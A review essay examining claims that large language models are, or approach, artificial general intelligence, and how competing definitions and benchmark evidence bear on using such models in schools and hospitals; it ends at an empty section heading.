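# Artificial general intelligence as a frame for education and health: what reviews of large AI models claim and how far the evidence supports them

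## The claim that language models are approaching general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do the range of intellectual work people do, at about human level or above. Researchers disagree about how wide that range must be, how well the system must perform and how much it must do unaided. Since 2023, some review articles on education and medicine have described large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as AGI or an early version of it. Teachers and doctors already use these models, and the people who run schools and hospitals have to judge whether a model that does well on one task can be expected to do well on another.

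### From narrow systems to language models

Until recently, nearly all the AI in schools and hospitals was narrow, meaning that each system did one task or a few related tasks, such as scoring essays or finding nodules on chest scans. Developers typically built each system from examples of its own task, and a hospital that wanted AI to do a second task needed a second system, which had to be tested separately.

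Developers build a large language model (LLM) by training a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, on enormous amounts of text. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training procedure adjusts the values to make the actual next word slightly more probable. The developers then train the model further to follow instructions and reason through problems. LLMs are one kind of foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Other foundation models work with images, sound or medical scans.

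In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser explains why Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks predicting the next word is a special task, even though it sounds narrow. To predict text well, a model needs grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Finishing a sentence about a patient with dangerously high potassium takes some medical knowledge, and finishing a worked equation takes algebra. Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. He says that language and reasoning are not clearly separated in LLMs. In humans, by contrast, brain damage can take away speech but leave the ability to do mathematics or play chess.

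Language models prompted talk of general intelligence because a user could ask one model, in ordinary words, to translate a letter, mark an essay, write a short program or suggest a diagnosis, and get a usable answer to each, although nobody had trained it for that particular task. Musser distinguishes how general a system is from how capable it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. People who hear "general intelligence" now tend to hear "very high intelligence" as well, but evidence for one is often not evidence for the other.

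### How strong a claim?

Writers who connect LLMs with AGI may be making any of three claims. The mildest is that LLMs are more general than earlier AI, and the range of tasks a single model handles is enough to establish this. A stronger claim is that LLMs are early forms of AGI. This implies that AGI requires only more of what LLMs already have, and that further development along the same line will supply it. The claim is hard to test because "early" specifies no date or threshold. The strongest claim is that AGI is already here, which requires someone to define the threshold for AGI.

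The best-known statement of the "early form" claim is "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, published in March 2023. They had access to GPT-4 before its release and tried it on problems from mathematics, programming, medicine, law and psychology. They invented many of the problems so that these were unlikely to be in the model's training data. One was to draw a unicorn by writing code in a language meant for scientific diagrams. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early, still incomplete version of AGI, but they also recorded failures in arithmetic and in tasks that need planning ahead. Most of the evidence came from demonstrations in which the researchers chose the problems and judged many of the answers, and outsiders did not have the version of the model that they used. GPT-4 is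 now several generations old, but the phrase "sparks of artificial general intelligence" is still in use.

Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further the same year. In an essay that Musser describes, they argued that AGI had already arrived because LLMs could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. The mildest claim rests on the same evidence, which supports this strongest claim only if generality alone, at any level of skill, is enough for AGI.

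In February 2026, four scholars from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science made a fuller academic case in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They answered yes. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they first argue that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like brain or superhuman abilities. No individual person meets those standards either. They then sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, the level of Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine tries to pass for human by text. (In a 2025 experiment at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.) The second is expert performance, with gold-medal results in olympiads and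 PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people ever achieve. The authors hold that leading LLMs reach the lower two tiers, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much less evidence.

Philosophers and others quickly criticized their argument in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. One commenter, Daniel Story, pointed out that the authors start from the tasks a human can do but later dismiss tasks that involve the body as an "anthropocentric bias". Excluding those tasks leaves a large part of nursing and surgery out of the definition, so the objection matters more in those fields than it may in philosophy.

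### September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. At the briefing its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day see the model as the arrival of AGI, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this answer as a sign that AGI is now a marketing term. The term once had legal force as a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

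Within days, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he had made the same declaration earlier in the year, that time citing the popularity of AI agents. Companies like OpenAI train their models on Nvidia's chips. Huang's commercial interest does not make his claim false, but it is a good reason to ask what evidence supports it.

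The AGI Society, an association with its own journal and conference on the subject, asked that question in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The Society then compared Astra's published results with the tests researchers have proposed since Turing's imitation game. It found evidence on several of the abilities those tests cover and no direct evaluation of others, and it noted that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

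The Society's report also warns that several systems together may be able to do things that none of them can do alone. At about the same time, OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalized and verified it. Likewise, reports that "AI" passed a medical examination and that "AI" tutored a class may describe different models, so readers should check which model each one used.

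Several researchers replied to Brockman by name. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he strongly expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, called the model impressive and probably a real advance in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but said that the key question, how robust its new abilities are, was still open. He expected it to do best in fields where a computer can check the answer and to run into trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Much of teaching and bedside medicine consists of such open-ended tasks. ARC Prize, whose puzzle test Brockman had cited, called the result meaningful progress in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* but said it was not claiming that Astra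 is AGI.

Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in the *Information Age* article that talk of an "AGI era" moves far too quickly from performance on particular tests to a claim about a new category of intelligence. Without a stable definition, she said, nobody can make that judgement. Walsh and Marcus are predicting failures, so new results could prove them wrong, but no test score could answer Johnson's objection, which is about what scores can establish. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to conceding her point when he called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term".

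Two researchers who pursued AGI when it was unfashionable are also unconvinced. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet, but would read far less than we do and learn better from it. Chen and colleagues had already replied to this kind of argument, in a passage that a commenter quoted at Daily Nous, that a chess master who needed ten years to reach mastery plays as well as one who needed a single year. That is a fair point about finished skill, but it is weaker for work that keeps producing unfamiliar cases, where the speed of learning is part of the skill.

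### Broad competence and pattern matching

Most of these exchanges depend on a distinction between broad competence and pattern matching. A model has broad competence if its success carries over to tasks, wordings and settings that differ from those in its training. It is pattern matching if its success depends on resemblance to training examples and drops when surface features change. Critics who call LLMs "stochastic parrots" mean that the models recombine patterns from their training text and must therefore fail on truly new problems.

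In a common type of textbook problem, a train leaves at nine and travels 180 kilometres at 60 kilometres an hour, and students work out that it arrives at noon. A teacher could then add that the train has eight carriages and stops for twenty minutes on the way. A model with broad competence ignores the carriages, adds the stop and answers 12:20. A model that is matching the familiar problem may still answer noon, or use the number of carriages in its calculation.

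Diagnosis is another example. In a textbook case of appendicitis, pain begins around the navel and moves to the lower right abdomen, and the patient has a fever and no appetite. A model that names the disease from that description has done what any medical student can do. But an eighty-year-old with appendicitis may report only a vague ache and have no fever. A model with broad competence would still consider appendicitis and suggest a scan, while one that depends on the usual cluster of words would rule it out.

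The difference is one of degree. Experienced doctors also rely on patterns, and a pupil who can solve a problem with new numbers but not with an added wait has still learned something. A useful test of a model measures how far a task can differ from the training examples before performance falls, and how steeply it then falls.

A right answer cannot show this by itself, since both kinds of model give noon for the ordinary train and appendicitis for the textbook patient. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made an extreme version of this point in the *Daily Nous* comments, writing that a large enough look-up table could in principle produce the correct output for any typed input, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a published reply in *Nature*, added that the statistical prediction of words offers a rival explanation for intelligent behaviour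 in LLMs, and that we have no such rival explanation for people. Chen and colleagues answer that we also infer other people's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and that the evidence accumulates. Leon Bergen, one of the four, grants that researchers lack a detailed account of how these abilities emerged, which makes Vannacci's rival explanation look less complete than it sounds.

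A school or a hospital can leave that dispute open. If a tool correctly answered every question from pupils or patients, they would not need to know whether it was intelligent. But any real table of answers is finite and cannot answer questions that are not in it. The buyer therefore needs to know whether a tool's correct answers in testing predict correct answers to questions that were not tested.

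### Review articles and the AGI label

Most teachers and clinicians will meet the claim in a review article, and reviews differ greatly in their methods and evidence. In a systematic review, researchers set a question in advance, search named databases with stated terms, apply written rules about which studies to include and usually grade the quality of each. Another team could repeat the search to check whether it finds the same studies. In a narrative review, researchers choose and describe the literature they consider important. This can be the better way to explain a young field, but readers can't tell what was left out. A position paper argues for a view and cites work that supports it. All three may appear in the same journal with similar reference lists. When a narrative review calls LLMs an early form of AGI, the reviewers often brought that framing to the literature, and the studies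 they cite may have tested something much narrower. Even a systematic review is no stronger than the studies it includes, and it is published long after the models in those studies have gone out of date.

The label matters because of what people infer from it. People who buy an essay-scoring program don't expect it to give careers advice. If they are told that the product is a general intelligence, its success with essays starts to look like a reason to trust it with careers advice, then with a distressed pupil. In a hospital, trust might extend from summarizing notes to advising on a dose. We make such inferences about human colleagues all the time, with some justification, because people who are good at one kind of intellectual work tend to be at least passable at related kinds. Only testing can show whether the same holds for an LLM.

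Some writers on education think waiting for a definition of AGI is a distraction. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, called Astra "Proto-AGI" the day after its release. He granted that the public evidence did not show robust human-level ability across real life, but argued that a system can make the assumptions underneath schooling obsolete before every philosopher agrees that it is AGI. He may well be right about homework, because a model that writes a passable essay changes what a homework essay can measure, whatever we call the model. But letting the model teach the class, or acting on its reading of a patient's symptoms, depends on the robustness that Bauschard says the evidence does not yet show.

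## Definitions of general intelligence and what each would count as evidence

Two people independently coined the term "artificial general intelligence". Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 for systems that would rival or surpass the human brain and could replace human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with it in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. The book also said that the system must be able to learn to solve problems it had no information about when it was built, a requirement researchers still disagree about. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes both early definitions.

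Companies now use their own definitions of AGI, and *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) lists three. Microsoft describes AGI as matching human performance at all tasks, Google DeepMind as being at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and OpenAI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. None of the three specifies which humans, yet a system could easily match the average adult at reading a heart tracing and still fall far short of the average cardiologist.

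### Economic value

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Showing that a system meets this definition would require comparing its finished work with that of human workers in a large share of occupations, and settling how much human supervision is allowed. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a more concrete version that Fletcher and Khan call the "Economic Turing Test". An AI agent passes for a given job if an employer hires it based on its work without knowing it is an AI. When agents can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money, Mann would say that "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, has arrived.

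Because the definition requires a system to outperform people only at "most" work, a system could meet it and still be unable to teach or provide health care. If those fields accounted for a fifth of all wages, a system that outperformed people in every other occupation would qualify even if it could not teach a child to read. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, also point out that legal, ethical or social obstacles may prevent a capable system from realizing the value of its work. For example, a model that could prescribe as safely as a doctor but had no licence to do so would not show up in economic data.

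Replacing workers is also poor evidence of ability. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that a system can displace people because it is cheap. For example, an examination board might switch to automatic marking that is slightly worse than its human markers but costs a hundredth as much. Profit is even weaker evidence. According to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The iPhone has earned sums of that order and is not intelligent. Sam Altman had by then moved away from any threshold. In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, he said he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time".

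### Speed of learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzle tests, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. As Fletcher and Khan explain, he argued that developers can get a high score on any task with enough training data or tuning, so the score alone is weak evidence that the system can generalize. In outline, his formula takes how different a new task is from what the system has practised, divides that by the knowledge and practice the system needed to master the task, and averages the result over many tasks.

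Two systems might read the charts from a new kind of hospital monitor equally well, even though one learned from 50 labelled charts and the other from 50,000. They would score the same on an ordinary accuracy test, but by Chollet's measure the first is far more intelligent. The difference doesn't matter to the hospital if the monitor and the patients stay the same for years. But in the first weeks of a new epidemic, when only 50 charts exist, only the first system would be useful. Teachers face a small version of this problem whenever a pupil makes a mistake that no textbook describes.

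Evidence that a system meets this definition would therefore be a record of how fast it learns tasks that its developers could not have prepared it for. The ARC puzzles, which people find easy, are an attempt to collect such evidence. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private set, and later models have scored higher. Aguilera Briones records two weaknesses: the puzzles may measure skill at one kind of abstract puzzle, and each new version of the test is harder than the last, so scores on different versions are not comparable. A system that learns grid puzzles quickly may not learn paediatrics quickly, so researchers would have to measure that separately.

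### Depth and breadth

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared nine existing definitions. All nine included the range of tasks a system can do (breadth), but some left out how well it does them (depth). Morris and colleagues argued that AGI requires both and proposed rating them separately. For breadth, a system is either narrow or general. For depth, they set five levels above "No AI". An Emerging system equals or somewhat outperforms an unskilled human. A Competent one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th and an Exceptional one the 99th, while a Superhuman one outperforms everyone. "Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so a system that reads X-rays is compared with people who read X-rays. A Competent rating would then mean that the system is at least as good as the median reader, which is much more useful for a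 hospital to know than that it outperforms the general public.

As of September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 at the lowest level of this framework, Emerging AGI. They rated the chatbots as Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple programs, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and anything that depends on getting facts right. A general system's rating depends on its performance over most tasks, and they wrote that nobody had yet achieved Competent AGI. The placement is easy to misquote because their table of examples lists leading language models twice, as Emerging AGI in the general column and, "for a subset of tasks", as Competent in the narrow one. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had argued that the same models were already AGI. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is essential, but held that a model which can write code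 or do mathematics without being reliably right is not yet good enough.

Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks count towards generality in their framework or what share of them a system must pass, though they expected the share to be very high and probably below 100%. Two careful raters could therefore put the same model at different levels. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel also objected to having only two values for breadth and proposed five. A tutoring program that covers all of school mathematics and nothing else supports their objection, because it is much broader than an essay scorer but far from general.

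Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from "No AI" through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to fully independent agent. Greater capability makes more of these arrangements possible, but people still choose among them. The paper names education and assessment as settings where "No AI" may remain the right choice however good the technology becomes. They argue that even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, learners will need an ordinary car to practise in, and examiners will need one to test them. Similarly, a class may need to write essays unaided because a model can write them well.

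Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tried to supply the missing measurements in March 2026. They divided cognition into ten faculties:

- perception, generation, attention, learning and memory;
- reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning;
- problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others.

Testers would give a system and people the same unpublished tasks for each faculty, under the same conditions, and report the percentage of people the system beats on each. The paper doesn't profile any real system, because good tests don't yet exist for several faculties, including learning, metacognition and social cognition, all of which teaching draws on heavily.

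The framework from Burnell and colleagues would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, whereas the 2023 levels compare it with people who have the relevant skill. A model at the 90th percentile on medical questions would be worse than many doctors if the comparison group is the general public, and better than nearly all of them if the group is doctors. Readers who see "90th percentile" in a review or a brochure need to know which group was used. Burnell and colleagues also warn that cognitive tests do not replace testing a system on the work it will do.

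### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) is the most detailed attempt to score real models. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its cognitive abilities and its skill at each. Its ten abilities come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on human test scores and which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

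| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total doubled in about two years, mostly through gains in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Some abilities did not improve, including long-term memory storage, on which both models scored zero. It covers tasks such as recalling what a user said yesterday or applying a correction from last week without a reminder. Human tutors do this constantly. A tutor who forgot every lesson overnight could still explain fractions well, but would not notice that a pupil had made the same mistake three weeks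 running.

Both models also scored zero for not making things up, which is worth four of the ten retrieval points. The other six are for producing ideas and words fluently, and both models earned all 4 of their points there. One sample question is about Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there. A medical equivalent would be a request for the dose in a guideline that doesn't exist, where a fluent invention is worse than no answer.

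Developers can work around both weaknesses by giving a model a very long text to read, so that it seems to remember, or by connecting it to a search engine, so that it looks facts up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. That objection may be right for a theory of intelligence, but it matters less to a clinic that will use the model and its search engine together, provided that somebody has tested the combination. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system and, in that case, giving people in the comparison group the same tools.

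A perfect score would not show that a model could do a doctor's job, because the tests cover what a well-educated adult knows and deliberately leave out specialized professional knowledge, movement and touch. The scores are also not fixed, since people grade the tasks by hand and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach their own totals. The two models in the table are now old, and their scores are not evidence about models released since, though Aguilera Briones was still arguing from the GPT-5 profile in June 2026.

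### How to average an uneven profile

The combined score is an ordinary average of the ten ability scores, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. For example, three hypothetical systems, each scored from 0 to 100 on ten abilities, all average 60.

| Invented profile | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten abilities at 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
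| Six at 80, four at 30 | 60 | 54 | 48 | 54 |
| Six at 100, four at 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. A single zero makes the product zero, so the last system scores zero however good it is at the other six abilities. The harmonic mean, ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, penalizes low scores even more.

The last column uses a method from Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. Fourati starts from a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*. Raise each score to the power *p*, take the ordinary mean of the results, and raise that to the power 1/*p*:

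M(*p*) = [(s₁^*p* + s₂^*p* + … + sₙ^*p*) / n]^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score in the profile. Fourati averages M(*p*) over every value of *p* from −1 to 1. The result equals the ordinary mean when a system scores the same on every ability. It is lower when the scores are uneven, and much lower if any of them is zero.

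On this measure GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7 and GPT-5 from 58 to 24. (Fourati's ordinary mean for GPT-5 is one point above the published total.) The results depend partly on how Fourati handles zeros, which break the formula when *p* is zero or negative. Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. Without this replacement, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 0 instead of 16, and with a replacement a thousand times smaller it would be 8. Fourati also observes that 24 is close to GPT-5's results on the second version of the ARC puzzles, which were between 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because the two scales need not agree.

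Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with a total score of 90 and no long-term memory would be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. That system has perfect scores on nine abilities and zero on the tenth, and Fourati's formula gives it about 37. Which number is fairer depends on the job. A hospital can use a model with poor vision for letters and keep it away from scans, so the weakness doesn't matter. It can't avoid a tendency to invent facts in this way, because that affects letters, summaries and advice alike. No general-purpose average can account for this difference, so a buyer does better to check the scores for the abilities the job needs.

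### Ten tasks and a deadline

AGI can also be judged by a list of difficult tasks, without averages or percentiles. In 2022 Gary Marcus proposed five: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. Morris and colleagues replied that failing such tasks may show that a system is not AGI, but passing them would not clearly show that it is.

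At the end of 2024 Marcus expanded the list to ten tasks with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and the two made a bet on it. They dropped the cooking task, kept the other four and added six. Three of the new tasks are writing short biographies without invented facts, writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours. The other three are producing, with little or no human help, books that could win a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays that could win an Oscar and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027. Marcus staked $2,000 and Brundage $20,000, with the money going to charity.

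Unlike the other definitions, the bet has a deadline and judges. GPT-6 Astra's formalization of a Navier–Stokes proof already bears on the proof task, although the bet requires success with arbitrary proofs from the literature. The list is a strange standard for AGI because almost no human could do eight of the ten tasks, which include writing a prize-winning book. It also allows failure on any two tasks, so Brundage could win even if AI still invented facts in biographies and cases in legal briefs, the two tasks closest to what a doctor or teacher would worry about.

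### Do current models already qualify?

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, who answered yes in their *Nature* comment, hold AI to a more ordinary standard, that of an individual person. Besides the test results already described, they cite readers who preferred literary texts by LLMs to those by human experts, and scientific hypotheses from LLMs that experiments later confirmed.

The zero for long-term memory in Hendrycks's profile need not rule out general intelligence in a machine, since a person with profound amnesia can still be intelligent. But no hospital would leave that person in sole charge of a ward, so general intelligence alone would not qualify a machine for that role.

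The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment moves from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as though the two were the same. The first is an old, loose idea about minds, while the second came with specific expectations about learning and autonomy. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make this historical argument more forcefully in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition, which measures an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter's formula adds up the agent's success in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, but its scope shows that success on a chosen set of tests was never meant to be enough. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen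 and colleagues reach their answer by weakening the definition.

The early definitions that Burnell and colleagues quote support their historical claim, but their other arguments are of mixed strength. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Productivity depends on how fast firms adopt a technology and change their habits, so the estimate is weak evidence about what AI can do. They also play down AI's mathematical results, arguing that AI recombined known techniques on problems that may have stayed open through neglect. They wrote this before OpenAI's model worked on Navier–Stokes, a problem that mathematicians had not neglected.

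They are more persuasive on judgement under uncertainty. A 2025 study compared how people and LLMs rate the reliability of news sources, and found that the models often reached the same verdicts as the human raters but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers. Doctors meet such evidence every day and need to know when to order another test before deciding.

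Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude from cases like this that behaviour cannot settle the matter, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. Morris and colleagues take the opposite view and define AGI by what a system can do, regardless of its internal processes. But the news study found its difference by looking at behaviour in cases where the evidence was poor, and a wide enough set of behavioural tests would include such cases. In practice, then, the disagreement is about how wide the tests have to be, and researchers can make progress on that without first agreeing on what understanding is.

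### Fixing the definition first, or dropping the term

Aguilera Briones thinks more test results won't end this argument, because the parties are measuring different things. The June 2026 proposal is to examine a definition before using it to judge any system, with five questions: whether it leads to a test that competent people would score the same way, whether it fixes the range of tasks in advance, whether it specifies how much the system must do unaided, whether it specifies whom to compare the system with, and whether the same rule will mean the same thing next year. A separate record covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a positive verdict and who may change the rules. None of the definitions that Aguilera Briones examined got top marks on all five.

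The demonstration uses a claim that many people have made in some form, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can succeed if "many tasks" is enough and the person making it may choose the tasks. It fails under Hendrycks's definition, which also refers to a well-educated adult but requires the system to match that adult on all ten abilities. It also fails under Chollet's definition. Under the Levels framework, the systems rate as "Emerging", and OpenAI's definition cannot be applied without evidence about jobs. All of these results rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so they do not carry over to Astra. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, and it has not yet been shown that independent raters would agree. A hospital or school authority can still usefully put the questions to a supplier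 who uses the word "general".

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that researchers should abandon AGI as a goal. They say the shared term gives a false impression that researchers have the same goals, and that a vague goal makes for poor science because almost any result can seem to support it. They also think that aiming at AGI hides value judgements behind technical language, rewards the pursuit of benchmark scores, and excludes experts and communities whose work AI is supposed to do. They recommend replacing it with many specific goals and involving more people in choosing them.

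Their concept of "generality debt" is the part of their argument that applies most directly to medicine. It means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what the tool is for. Engineers test a product under its normal operating conditions, but a product advertised for every purpose has no normal operating conditions. A hospital that buys a general assistant without deciding how to use it has postponed the safety testing, and its staff may end up doing that testing on patients.

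Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the objection that a bad definition should be replaced with a better one. They concede that the Levels framework avoids some of the problems they describe and that they cannot rule out further improvement. But they argue that the words "general" and "intelligence" now carry so much cultural weight that people will keep making loose claims however carefully researchers define them. Events so far support this prediction. When Greg Brockman welcomed the world to the AGI era, nearly three years after the Levels framework appeared, he used neither that framework nor any other definition.

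Morris and colleagues defend the term AGI because many goals, forecasts and fears about AI already refer to it, so they would rather make it measurable than leave it vague. Burnell and colleagues add that without measurement, claims about progress will remain subjective. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because even if researchers gave up AGI as a goal, companies would still sell single models for hundreds of purposes, and someone would still have to test how well success at one purpose predicts success at another.

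## What review articles on education and health claim

In April 2023, a few weeks after "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" appeared, Latif, Mai and colleagues (2023), a group based mainly at the University of Georgia, posted *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) for Education*. The long paper discusses what AGI would mean for schools, covering educational goals, teaching methods, curriculum design, assessment, the role of teachers and ethics. Its first version came out some months before Morris and colleagues published their levels of AGI, and its last is from March 2024. Other reviewers have since applied the idea of AGI to medical training and to every stage of education from nursery school onwards.

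### An early review of AGI in education

Latif and colleagues define AGI as machine intelligence that can understand, learn and do any intellectual work a person can. They add that it acts without constant supervision, learns across different fields, changes with experience, and sets and pursues its own goals. They say ChatGPT and GPT-4 handle language and reasoning better than earlier models, and conclude, without citing anyone, that "many researchers consider these large models preliminary versions of AGI systems".

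A chatbot in spring 2023 met very little of Latif and colleagues' definition of AGI. It responded only when a user typed something, and its parameters didn't change during use, so it learned nothing lasting from a conversation. Yet Latif and colleagues write that AGI can learn from its interactions with students and become a better teacher over time. Two years later, even GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in the profile from Hendrycks and colleagues. LLMs' gains in language and reasoning support the mild claim that they are more general than earlier models, but don't show that they are an early form of AGI as Latif and colleagues define it.

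It is also hard to tell when the paper is describing the present. The abstract of the April 2023 version calls AGI a future technology, but the first paragraph of the introduction says it has already "revolutionized various facets of human life". The paper soon calls AGI a goal that is still difficult to reach, and later refers to ChatGPT and GPT-4 as "AGI tools". This makes it unclear what support is needed for claims such as the one that AGI-driven systems can find a student's weaknesses and offer suitable material. That claim needs a study if it describes existing systems, or an argument if it is a forecast.

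The claims about emotion have the same problem. Latif and colleagues say that AGI represents a significant leap in human-level tasks, including understanding emotions and social interactions. They cite software that tracks a student's gaze or facial expression, and chatbots that judge the emotional tone of messages, but give no figures for how often either is right. Elsewhere they accept that AI cannot fully replicate the guidance, motivation and emotional support teachers provide, which fits the evidence better.

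Latif and colleagues write that the use of AGI in schools "lacks substantial practical and empirical evidence". One of the few classroom studies they describe is a pilot with 53 high-school students, who agreed more strongly that ChatGPT could be useful after using it in science lessons. This finding is about the students' opinions and doesn't show that they learned more. Other examples include a seventh-grade teaching unit on energy sources, with a marking guide and exam questions, and an outline for a university course, all written by ChatGPT. These show that it could produce plausible teaching materials on request. Randomized trials with students came later, but Latif and colleagues already write in their conclusion that they have presented evidence for AGI's potential to revolutionize education.

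In April 2023 they called the paper a comprehensive review of the literature. By March 2024 they called it a position paper, drawing on studies from 2018 to 2023, though they named no databases they had searched. The new description is more accurate, but the title stayed the same, so a reader who sees it in another paper's reference list may still take the paper for a survey of the evidence.

The first version expands AGI in three ways: "artificial general intelligence", "Artificial Generative Intelligence" and "Advanced General Intelligence". These may be slips by a large group writing quickly. But much of the paper becomes ordinary and believable if the G stands for "generative", because a generative model produces text or images and can certainly draft a lesson plan, whereas "general" implies much more than that.

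Xiaoming Zhai, a corresponding author on the paper, had given a similar warning in 2022. Zhai and Joseph Krajcik described several ways people misjudge AI, including expecting more of it than it can realistically do. Latif and colleagues cite that warning in their section on ethics.

### How findings on AI became findings on AGI

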